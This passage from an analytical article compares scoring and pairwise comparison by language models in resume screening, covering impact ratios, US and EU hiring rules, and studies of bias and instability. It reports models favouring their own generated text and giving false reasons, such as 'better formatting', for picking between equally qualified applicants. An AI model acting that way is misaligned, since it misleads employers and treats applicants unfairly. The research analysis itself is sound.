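| Cutoff that admits 1% of the lower group | 1% | 1.3% | 0.77 | 0.08 |

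The ratio falls because a bell curve thins out faster and faster towards its end. For a small gap d, it is approximately

impact ratio ≈ e<sup>−d·h</sup>,

where h is the height of the lower group's curve at the cutoff divided by the share of the group above it. At the three cutoffs in the table, h is 0.80, 1.75 and 2.67.

Group disparity measures the gap in percentage points, which instead shrinks from 4.0 at the loosest cutoff to 0.3 at the strictest.

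Gaps of this size occur in real tests. The models Rozado tested rated women 0.09 standard deviations higher than men with the same resumes. If those ratings followed bell curves, the impact ratio would be 0.86 with a cutoff that admits 10% of men and 0.79 with one that admits 1%.

Pairwise comparison has the same problem. If a model always picks the applicant it would have scored higher, ranking applicants by their number of wins gives the same order as scoring, and so the same top five. The 52.8% applies to a single comparison between two random applicants, not to the shortlist.

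Comparisons between counterfactual resumes can make a small gap look large. If a model adds 0.1 standard deviations to the score of every resume with a woman's name, the woman's copy of a resume beats the man's copy every time. But a woman wins only 52.8% of the time against a man with a different resume. The win rate between copies therefore shows how consistent the model's preference is, but not how much it affects choices between different applicants.

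### Equal averages with unequal spreads

Groups can also have the same average score but different spreads. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 in the first group and 1.2 in the second. Each group wins half of the pairwise comparisons between them. But a cutoff that admits 5% of the first group admits 8.5% of the second, an impact ratio of 0.59. A cutoff that admits 1% of the first group admits 2.6% of the second, and the ratio drops to 0.38.

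The second group has more very high scores and more very low ones, so it has an advantage only when the cutoff is high. If the employer sets the cutoff low enough to admit 95% of the first group, it admits 91.5% of the second.

*JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calls these two problems level bias and spread bias. Level bias is a difference in average outcomes between copies of the same resumes, and spread bias is a difference in their variance. The paper uses a distinction from labour economics to divide level bias into statistical and taste-based bias. Statistical bias comes from using gender to guess what the resume leaves out, so it changes as the model gets more information. Taste-based bias stays the same however much the resume reveals.

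They tested ten models on 300 real resumes from healthcare, finance and construction. Each resume had three versions, one marked "Gender: Male", one marked "Gender: Female" and one with no gender marked. The models scored each version separately from 0 to 10, and the researchers then ranked the three versions of each resume by score. They chose this over asking the models to rank the versions because models often refuse to choose between groups but almost never refuse to score.

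Wang and colleagues found a significant level bias against men in at least one industry for seven of the ten models, and it was strongest in healthcare. For eight models, the bias did not change with resume length, which suggests it was not statistical. They found no spread bias in any model.

That last result is weaker than it looks because it is based on the variance of the ranks, not of the scores. Suppose a model scores strong resumes higher and weak ones lower when they carry the female label, and the unmarked version always scores between the female and male versions. The female version then ranks first for strong resumes and third for weak ones, while the male version does the reverse. Both sets of ranks have the same mean and variance, even though women's scores are more spread out. Detecting this requires comparing the scores themselves.

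### Do average gaps predict who gets selected?

In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024) tested how well common measures of bias predict unequal selection. Ten open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama 2 and Gemma, judged from resumes whether candidates were a good fit for one of four jobs. The probability a model gave to "yes" was the candidate's score. The researchers then simulated 1,800 selections from pools of eight candidates, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups.

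Each group's gap with white men in average score was only weakly correlated with its gap in the share selected. The correlation was 0.13 when one candidate in eight was selected, and it stayed between 0.13 and 0.19 as the number selected rose to five. An auditor who used average scores to pick the fairest model would often have preferred one that selected the groups less equally than another.

A statistic based on pairs had a correlation of 0.86. It pairs every white man with every candidate from the other group, then subtracts the share of pairs in which the white man has the higher score from the share in which the other candidate does. If the other candidate's win rate is w, this equals 2w − 1. Cyberey and colleagues formed the pairs from individual scores, so the models never compared two candidates. Any employer that keeps its scores can calculate the statistic without running the model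 again.

The gap in average scores predicted unequal selection poorly because most scores were close together near the top and a few were very low. Suppose nine of ten women score 0.99 and one scores 0.40, while ten men all score 0.98. The women's average is lower, at 0.931, but the woman scores higher in 90% of woman-man pairs, and nine women and no men pass a cutoff of 0.985. On a second task, grading essays, the scores were more balanced, and the average gap had a correlation of 0.89 with unequal selection, close to the 0.94 for the pairwise measure.

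The pair statistic can also miss a disparity. It would be 0 in the example with spreads of 1 and 1.2, even though the impact ratio there is 0.59. Cyberey and colleagues selected at least one candidate in eight, so their results don't show how well the statistic works for an employer that selects one in a hundred. That employer would do better to calculate selection rates at the cutoff it uses.

The models in that study are now old. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, tested nine somewhat newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on about 10,000 real applications. They removed names and other personal details, had each model score the applications, and counted those scoring at or above the median as selected. The ratio of the lowest to the highest selection rate among racial groups ranged from 0.64 for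 o3-mini to 0.81 for DeepSeek R1. The same ratio for gender was between 0.85 and 1.00.

For GPT-4o, with the median score as the cutoff, 59.3% of Native American applicants and 76.6% of Asian applicants passed, a ratio of 0.77. The margin of error was 0.07 either way, so the true ratio could be above 0.8. But the median is a lenient cutoff, and a stricter one could lower the ratio. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, these rates imply that the group means differ by about 0.49 standard deviations. At a cutoff that 10% of the lower-scoring group passed, 21% of the higher-scoring group would pass, for a ratio of 0.47.

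Anzenberg and colleagues attribute the gaps to bias in the language models. Their data cannot establish this, because the applicants were real people whose qualifications may differ. The researchers also work for Eightfold, whose product, Match Score, had the best ratio in the study (0.96 for race).

Unequal selection may also reflect a model that is unstable in general. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found uneven selection across groups when models retrieved resumes for job postings, but some of the rankings were about as sensitive to non-demographic changes as to demographic ones.

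### From a preference in pairs to a shortlist

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, measured a preference based on the source of the text, rather than the applicant's gender or ethnicity, in both pairs and shortlists. They took 2,245 resumes that people had written before chatbots were common and had language models write a new opening summary for each. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one, shown in random order, with no ties allowed.

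Most models strongly preferred their own text. After adjusting for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, Xu and colleagues estimated GPT-4o's preference at 82 percentage points, so it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time. The other large models' preferences ranged from 67 to 79 points. In a smaller test, three models favoured their own summaries even when human judges thought the human-written version was better.

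Xu and colleagues gave a model ten summaries, one human and one AI version for each of five candidates, and asked for a shortlist of four. They repeated this 30 times in each of 24 occupations with three models. The AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. These figures come from a separate prompt, so they were not calculated from the pairwise results.

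The percentages could describe either the ratio between the two selection rates or the difference between them in percentage points. If they describe the ratio, AI versions took about 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places, and the impact ratio was between 0.81 and 0.63. If they describe the difference, which is how Xu and colleagues use "more likely" for the pairwise results, AI versions took about 2.6 to 3.5 places.

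The shortlists were less one-sided than the pairs. If the preference for a model's own text had outweighed every difference between candidates, AI versions would have taken almost all four places. Each pair compared versions for the same candidate, so differences between people could not offset that preference. In the lists, the candidates differed, and choosing four of ten summaries is also a lenient selection.

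The writing tool is not a legally protected trait, but groups may use it at different rates. Suppose the employer's model makes applicants who used the tool 60% more likely to be shortlisted, and 60% of men but only 40% of women used it. If both groups were equally qualified, women's selection rate would be 1.24 / 1.36 = 0.91 times men's. A test that swaps names on otherwise identical resumes would not detect this difference.

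Xu and colleagues reduced the preference in two ways. Telling the model to ignore whether a human or an AI wrote the text cut GPT-4o's preference from 82 to 61 points and Llama 3.3 70B's from 79 to 30. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote cut the preference to between 23 and 30 points for all three large models. These reductions were measured in pairwise comparisons, and the effect on shortlists could be smaller or larger.

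### The four-fifths rule and its uncertain future

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the Act also covers practices that look neutral but exclude one group disproportionately, even if the employer didn't intend it. Lawyers call this disparate impact, to distinguish it from disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of a protected trait.

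The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

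A low ratio doesn't decide a lawsuit. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department, describes three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes the disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

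The third step makes the choice between scoring and comparison legally relevant. If one method selected applicants from each group at more equal rates and identified good applicants just as well, a rejected applicant could name it as the alternative.

In the same opinion, issued on 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concludes that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. It argues that making employers liable for unequal results alone pushes them to make decisions based on race. It would hold employers liable only for practices that suggest intentional discrimination, and it presumes that most selection procedures are related to the job. An arbitrary practice could still create liability, and a model that favours one hobby over another for no reason might count as one, although courts would have to decide this.

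The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) says that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned to publish its final withdrawal of the Guidelines in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Law360 reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. If the January date holds, the Guidelines remain in force through December 2026.

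Withdrawing them would not abolish disparate impact, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991. Private plaintiffs and state agencies could still use it, and the EEOC's withdrawal would not cover the other agencies' interpretation of the Guidelines. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the EEOC has already decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal objected, pointing to the growing use of AI tools that may be biased.

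Employers can also face discrimination claims for correcting a disparity. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a fire department promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. An employer that discards a model's shortlist after seeing the impact ratio could face a similar claim. The Court gave employers more freedom to consider fairness while designing a test, before anyone takes it. Trying out models on fictional resumes happens at that stage. The Office of Legal Counsel is stricter and treats even neutral steps as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to change the racial balance.

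### How the legal terms relate to bias tests

The formula for group disparity resembles the one for disparate impact, since both compare groups' results. But a bias test with counterfactual resumes is closer to a test for disparate treatment, because disparate impact concerns an employer's real applicants.

Disparate treatment and disparate impact can each occur without the other. Suppose a model ignores names but rejects anyone with a career break. Changing the name on a resume never changes the result, but if more women than men have taken breaks, the impact ratio may be low. A model that favours men for half the jobs and women for the other half treats applicants differently by gender, but its overall selection rates for men and women may be equal.

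If changing only the name on a resume turns a rejection into an interview, the name made the difference for that resume, which looks like treatment "because of" race or sex. Wang and colleagues classify both level and spread bias as disparate treatment, but that goes too far as a legal conclusion. Disparate treatment usually depends on the employer's motive, and an employer may not know that its software reacts to names. A changed result for a fictional applicant also doesn't prove that a real applicant lost an interview because of their name. The evidence of disparate treatment is weaker still for markers such as languages, which may be relevant to the job.

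### New York's rule and the median

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires a bias audit of automated tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions in hiring. Employers must publish a summary of the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates impact ratios from the selection rates. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the scoring rate, the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor can then audit the tool without knowing each employer's cutoff, but the median can be far from the cutoff that decides who gets an interview.

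If two groups are the same size and their mean scores differ by 0.1 standard deviations, 52% of the higher-scoring group and 48% of the lower-scoring group are above the overall median. The audit's ratio would be 0.92, even if an employer applied a cutoff to the same scores that gave a ratio of 0.77. In the example with unequal spreads, the audit's ratio would be 1, because half of each group is above the median.

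Ties at the median also matter, because the ratio of selection rates depends on whether tied applicants count as selected. Suppose a tool gives scores of 3, 4 or 5. In group A, 20% of applicants get a 5, 60% a 4 and 20% a 3. In group B, the shares are 10%, 70% and 20%. If only scores above the median of 4 count, the selection rates are 20% and 10%, a ratio of 0.5. If scores at the median count too, both rates are 80%, and the ratio is 1. This choice also affects real results. In Anzenberg and colleagues' GPT-4o figures, 68% of both men and women are in the selected half, which suggests that many applicants tied at the median.

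### What would a comparison tool report?

Local Law 144 has separate calculations for tools that select and tools that score, but none for tools that compare applicants two at a time. An auditor could treat each applicant's number of wins as a score, treat each win as a selection, or count only a place on the final shortlist as a selection. The table applies these options to two large groups of equal size whose mean scores differ by 0.1 standard deviations, assuming that the applicant with the higher score always wins.

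| What the auditor counts | Lower group | Higher group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins in all comparisons | 48.6% | 51.4% | 0.95 |
| Applicants with more wins than the median | 48.0% | 52.0% | 0.92 |
| Wins in comparisons between the groups | 47.2% | 52.8% | 0.89 |
| Applicants on a very short shortlist | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.77 |

All four ratios describe the same tool and the same applicants. The first is closest to 1 because half of the comparisons are between members of the same group, and the average win rate in those is always 50%. The last ratio describes what applicants experience, but the vendor can calculate it only if it knows how many people each employer interviews. A vendor could instead report the ratio for several shortlist lengths, such as the top 50%, 10% and 1%.

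The ratio also depends on how ties are counted. In JobFair, Wang and colleagues adapted the New York calculation to their ranked scores by counting both versions of a resume as selected when they tie. If 90% of pairs tie and women win the rest, the selection rate is 90% for men and 100% for women, a ratio of 0.90. Counting each tie as half a win instead gives rates of 45% and 55%, a ratio of 0.82.

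### The EU's requirements for hiring systems

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, and requires measures such as risk management, checks of the data for possible bias, and human oversight. It does not set an impact ratio, so a provider has to decide which measure of group differences to use and whether to apply it at the median or at a realistic cutoff.

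The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, with December 2027 as the latest start date for hiring systems.

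## Which method better identifies the stronger applicant?

Under US law, a rejected applicant who proposes a less discriminatory screening method must show that it works equally well for the employer. Accuracy also matters for fairness, because a screener that ignores qualifications can still meet either ideal. Researchers therefore also need to test screeners on unequal resumes, where they know which applicant is stronger.

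The results so far slightly favour scoring, because the order of the resumes and irrelevant features of the text affect comparisons more than scores. But the evidence is indirect, since most tests comparing the two methods used text other than resumes, and the one that used resumes measured accuracy differently for each method.

### Resume pairs with a known better applicant

Castleman and colleagues started from 186 job descriptions, mostly in technology and sales. For each job, a language model wrote a resume that met every required qualification and nothing more. Adding one, two or three of the job's preferred qualifications gave a stronger applicant, and removing one, two or three required ones gave a weaker applicant. Nine models then compared pairs in random order and could decline to choose. The study did not test scoring.

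The table shows how often seven of the models picked the stronger applicant. Where a cell has two figures, the lower one is for resumes written by Claude Sonnet 4 and the higher one for resumes written by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% |
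| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 84–93% | 91–95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 74–77% | 73–81% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% |

The first column probably matters most to employers, since applicants close to the cutoff may differ in only one or two qualifications.

For the median model, 93% of errors were needless ties, in which the model refused to choose. In the other 7%, it chose the weaker applicant. Accuracy alone can therefore be misleading, as the results for software engineering jobs show.

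| Model | Picked the stronger | Declined to choose | Picked the weaker | Declined between equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 3% | 0% | 95% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 4% | 0% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 4% | 2% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 12% | 14% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 26% | 2% | 96% |

The two Llama models had similar accuracy, but the smaller one picked the weaker applicant seven times as often. An employer whose recruiters review undecided pairs would do much better with the larger model.

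Gemma 3 12B almost always chose the stronger applicant when there was one, but it also chose a winner in 63% of the pairs where neither applicant was stronger. It would have ranked among the best models in a test with only unequal pairs. Castleman and colleagues found that models sometimes correctly described two applicants as equally qualified, then gave a false reason for choosing one, such as "better formatting".

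The wording of the prompt also affects how readily a model declares a tie, so an auditor who tests a model with one prompt learns little about how it will behave with another. When Castleman and colleagues rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning, the share of equal pairs in which Gemma declined to choose rose from 37% to 89%, but its accuracy on unequal pairs fell from 96% to 69%.

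Accuracy was lower with real resumes. Castleman and colleagues took anonymised resumes from Reddit, added any missing requirements and varied the qualifications as before. For software jobs, average accuracy fell by 9 percentage points, and Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 72% to 43%.

Some of the answers treated as correct are debatable. In one example, seven of eight models declined to choose between an applicant with a computer science degree from Harvard and one who listed no education. Castleman and colleagues count this as an error, but the job accepted practical experience in place of a degree, so a tie may have been reasonable.

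### Who wins when the model has to choose?

Castleman and colleagues also forced the models to choose between equally qualified applicants. White men had the lowest selection rates, while women and Black applicants often won more than half of their comparisons. GPT-5 selected the groups at nearly equal rates. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most accurate model when one applicant was better qualified, but it did not treat the groups equally. For a sales job that required German, the gaps were smaller or reversed.

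Some gaps remained when the models could decline to choose. For nurse practitioner jobs, GPT-4o-mini picked the Black applicant in 42% of equally qualified pairs and the White applicant in 21%. GPT-5 picked each in 8%. For software engineering jobs, the published figures show White applicants ahead, but the figures by race are identical to those by gender for all nine models, so one set probably repeats the other by mistake.

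Castleman and colleagues suspect that training against bias has over-corrected some models. Another possible cause is how the resumes signalled each applicant's group. Half of the equal pairs used only names, and the other half used invented awards and positions. When resumes used names alone and models could decline to choose, they wrongly picked applicants from each of the four groups 10% to 12% of the time. With awards and positions, the rate was 14% for White men and 22% to 25% for the other groups. The White men's resumes listed bodies such as the "European Men's Professional Association", which models may treat as more unusual than an association for women or Black professionals. The larger gap may therefore reflect the awards as well as the groups.

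### Scores and comparisons of the same resumes

Roy and colleagues used the same approach to test six answer formats on jobs in India. For each of 14 jobs, they made a baseline resume with all the required qualifications, seven versions that lacked one to three of them, and seven that added one to three preferred qualifications. This gave 210 resumes, and four models judged each one 20 times.

For the formats that judge one resume at a time, the researchers checked whether the average judgment moved in the right direction after each change. The table gives the share of jobs where it did, averaged over the four models.

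| Change to the resume | Yes or no | Category from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One required qualification removed | 32% | 70% | 86% |
| Three required qualifications removed | 54% | 84% | 98% |
| One preferred qualification added | 11% | 29% | 79% |
| Three preferred qualifications added | 11% | 34% | 91% |

Scores from 0 to 100 reflected the changes best, but this test also favors them. Any change in the average score counts, however small, and random variation alone would move it in the right direction about half the time. By contrast, a yes-or-no decision can't improve if the model already shortlists the baseline applicant every time.

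For a backend software job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the resume lost three required qualifications, but the model shortlisted both versions every time when giving a yes-or-no decision. A score cutoff chosen to match those decisions would not have helped, because it was 53, below both averages. An employer should therefore base the cutoff on resumes that its own recruiters have judged.

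The checklist format asks whether each qualification is present. With this format, all four models reliably noticed added qualifications, but the share of missing ones they detected ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

In the comparisons, all four models picked the stronger resume more often when it came second. The increase was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These two models picked it less than half the time when it came first. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker resume was more likely to win in that order, but this doesn't follow, because some of the remaining verdicts may have been ties. When the models ranked four resumes, the strongest was most likely to win if it came last.

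These results describe each order separately, but a careful employer would run the comparison in both orders and average the outcomes. The results show that comparing in only one order is unreliable, but not that scoring is better than comparing in both orders.

Fifteen experts checked whether the edits made the resumes stronger or weaker as intended. They agreed that the edits had done so in about 80% of 186 judgments, even though the forms highlighted what had changed. A model that departs from the intended order is therefore not always wrong.

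Roy and colleagues also tested Indian surnames and found no overall effect on scores, but some individual scores diverged when a resume lacked some qualifications. GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" and "Pooja Duraisamy" 85 each for an IT job. After the researchers removed two required qualifications from the resume, it gave them 55 and 78. Nadar was among the surnames associated with India's protected castes and tribes, but other gaps favoured that group. These cases are hand-picked, but a name test that used only fully qualified applicants would not have revealed these gaps.

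### Irrelevant features can mislead both methods

An applicant can sound more impressive without being better qualified. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how much this helps under each method, using chatbot answers instead of resumes. Four open-weight models compared answers in pairs and also scored each answer from 1 to 7. The researchers then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its factual content. The rewrite reversed the models' preference in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when the preference was based on scores.

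Part of the difference may come from how often scores tie. Two equally good answers received the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, while pairwise comparisons ended in a tie in only 2% to 7%. A model that usually gives similar texts the same score has fewer chances to be misled, but it may also miss real differences, as GPT-4o did in Wang, Zhang and Choi's experiment.

Other results from Tripathi and colleagues suggest that scores did respond to differences in quality. In one test, the worse answer broke one or more formatting instructions, and both methods usually detected it, especially if it broke several. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, while scores remained about as accurate.

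Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found in *The Comparative Trap* that the better method depends on the texts. GPT-4o agreed with human judges on ordinary chatbot answers 69% of the time when it compared two answers and 52% when it scored each separately. Scoring did better on answers written to look good but disobey the instruction, by 16 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 2 for GPT-4o, so newer models may be harder to mislead in this way.

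Jeong and colleagues read 100 of the models' explanations that had led to a wrong choice, and 64 of them correctly described the flaws in the worse answer.

Results from other tasks are also mixed. *MENLO* (2025), which tested judgments of language quality in 47 languages, found comparison more accurate than scoring. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) found scoring more accurate or equally accurate on three sets of political texts when the scoring prompt included five examples. In *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (2026), the "candidates" were options such as software tools and parts of web pages. Models trained to score options separately did better on some tasks, and models that were given all the options together did better on others.

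Scoring resumes separately does not make the results stable either. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) created 102 fictitious applicants, six for each of 17 occupations. They presented every applicant in five ways: as bullet points, with redundant text, in paragraphs, in polished AI prose, and with the kind of damage caused when software extracts text from a document. An automatic check rejected versions that changed the facts. Small open-weight models scored each resume alone, and the researchers then compared the scores.

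Llama 3.1 8B was the most accurate model, giving the stronger applicant a higher score in 78% of pairs. But 30% of its results changed when both resumes were switched to another presentation. The share ranged from 28.5% to 45.6% across the models. The order of the resumes cannot explain these changes, because each model was given only one resume at a time.

Some of the changes are less serious than they sound, because about a fifth of the pairs were between applicants of the same level, for whom a single point can create or break a tie. Even if all of those results had changed, the overall rate would be only about 20%, so some results between applicants of different levels must also have changed. A change can also correct an earlier mistake.

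Tripathi and colleagues found a rate of 9% for scores, but they changed only one text in each pair and used larger models, so their figure is not comparable with these rates. The resume experiment also did not include direct comparisons, which might have been more or less stable.

For Qwen2.5 7B, text-extraction damage changed 47% of the results, polished AI prose changed 40% and redundant text changed 25%. An employer whose software garbles some resume layouts could therefore help or hurt applicants for reasons unrelated to their skills.

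### Can good pairwise choices form a cycle?

Castleman and colleagues argue that if a model makes valid pairwise choices, an employer can use them to rank a whole pool, because the choices cannot form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This is true only for the pairs that their two rules cover.

Suppose a job calls for SQL, Docker and Redis, three common software tools, and three otherwise equal applicants each know two of them. A knows SQL and Docker, B knows Docker and Redis, and C knows Redis and SQL. No applicant has everything another has plus something more, and no two have the same qualifications, so a model could pick A over B, B over C and C over A without breaking either rule. Real applicants often differ like this, each with a strength the other lacks.

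Valid choices may not determine the ranking even if there are no cycles. If A is better than B but the rules don't specify how C compares with either, C could come first, second or third.

Cycles are common enough to matter. If a coin toss decided every pair, 25% of groups of three would form a cycle. In tests on chatbot answers, Tripathi and colleagues found cycle rates of 7.6% for Llama 3 70B and 10.8% for Llama 3 8B. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which used long answers to questions, reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. A pool of 41 applicants contains 10,660 groups of three, so a rate of 4.7% would mean about 500 cycles.

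An employer can count them from the applicants' win totals if every comparison has a winner. In any group of three without a cycle, exactly one applicant beats the other two. An applicant with s wins does this in s(s − 1)/2 groups. With n applicants, the number of cycles is therefore

n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2,

where the sum runs over all applicants. If four applicants have 3, 1, 1 and 1 wins, there are four groups of three, and the top applicant accounts for three of them. The remaining group is a cycle.

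Averaging the verdicts from both orders helps, but it doesn't remove all the inconsistency. In their study of chatbots, Xu and colleagues found that position bias caused only some of it. When they averaged verdicts over a whole set of instructions, the overall ranking of the chatbots no longer contained cycles (A beats B, B beats C, but C beats A). An employer can't do the same, because it has only one job description for each vacancy.

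More comparisons may not help either. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether models have one consistent ranking that random errors obscure. Random errors could not explain the inconsistencies in any model or dataset it tested. If a model values experience most in one comparison and education most in the next, repeating the comparisons will not resolve the contradiction.

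In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three small open-weight models decide which of two homeless households should get housing first, or which of two emergency patients needed care more urgently. Such choices can form inconsistent cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In simulations with evenly spaced Bradley–Terry strengths, cycles become rarer as the pool grows, because most pairs are then far apart in strength. With the real cases, the rate of cycles stayed roughly constant as the pool grew.

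Few cycles did not guarantee a stable ranking. Llama 3 8B had the fewest cycles in all four datasets, but Qwen2.5 7B had the most repeatable rankings, despite having the most cycles in three. A model that produces the same cycles each time can still produce the same ranking. Pokharel and colleagues therefore recommend checking both cycles and repeatability.

They also consider cycles a fairness problem. When verdicts contradict each other, a person's rank depends partly on how the software resolves the contradictions, which is arbitrary even if all demographic groups do equally well. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and all three compete for the last interview, their results against one another give no reason to choose one over the others.

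In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a specialised judging model compared 80 texts and produced cycles in only 0.8% of groups of three. Reversing the order of the two texts changed its choice in 37% of the pairs where it was least confident, but in none of the 12,103 pairs where its confidence exceeded 95%. An employer could have a recruiter review the pairs where the model's confidence is low.

Scores can't form cycles, because applicants who score 82, 80 and 75 can only be ranked in that order. But a ranking without cycles can still be wrong, and the resumes with altered presentation show that it can also be unstable.

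### Assessing each resume before comparing

Jeong and colleagues proposed a hybrid method called PRePair. The model first writes an assessment of each text without seeing the other. It then compares the two texts, using a prompt that includes both assessments.

The hybrid raised accuracy on the deceptive answers from 36% to 54% for GPT-3.5 and from 68% to 78% for GPT-4o-mini, but GPT-4o remained at 86%. When GPT-4o-mini wrote both assessments while looking at both answers, it reached only 69%, so most of its improvement came from assessing each answer alone. On ordinary answers, the hybrid lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points for GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini and made no difference for GPT-4o. Its effect on resume screening is unknown.

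The hybrid adds little computation for an employer that already compares every pair, because the software can reuse each assessment. With 41 applicants, it adds 41 runs to the 1,640 needed for comparisons in both orders. The comparison prompts also become longer. But a mistake in a reused assessment, such as omitting a nursing licence, can affect all 80 of that applicant's comparisons.

An employer can reduce the number of runs by scoring everyone and comparing only the applicants near the cutoff. If ten of the 41 applicants are close to it, scoring takes 41 runs and comparing the ten with one another in both orders takes 90, for a total of 131. This uses comparisons where small differences matter most, but an applicant whose score is far lower than it should be is never compared.
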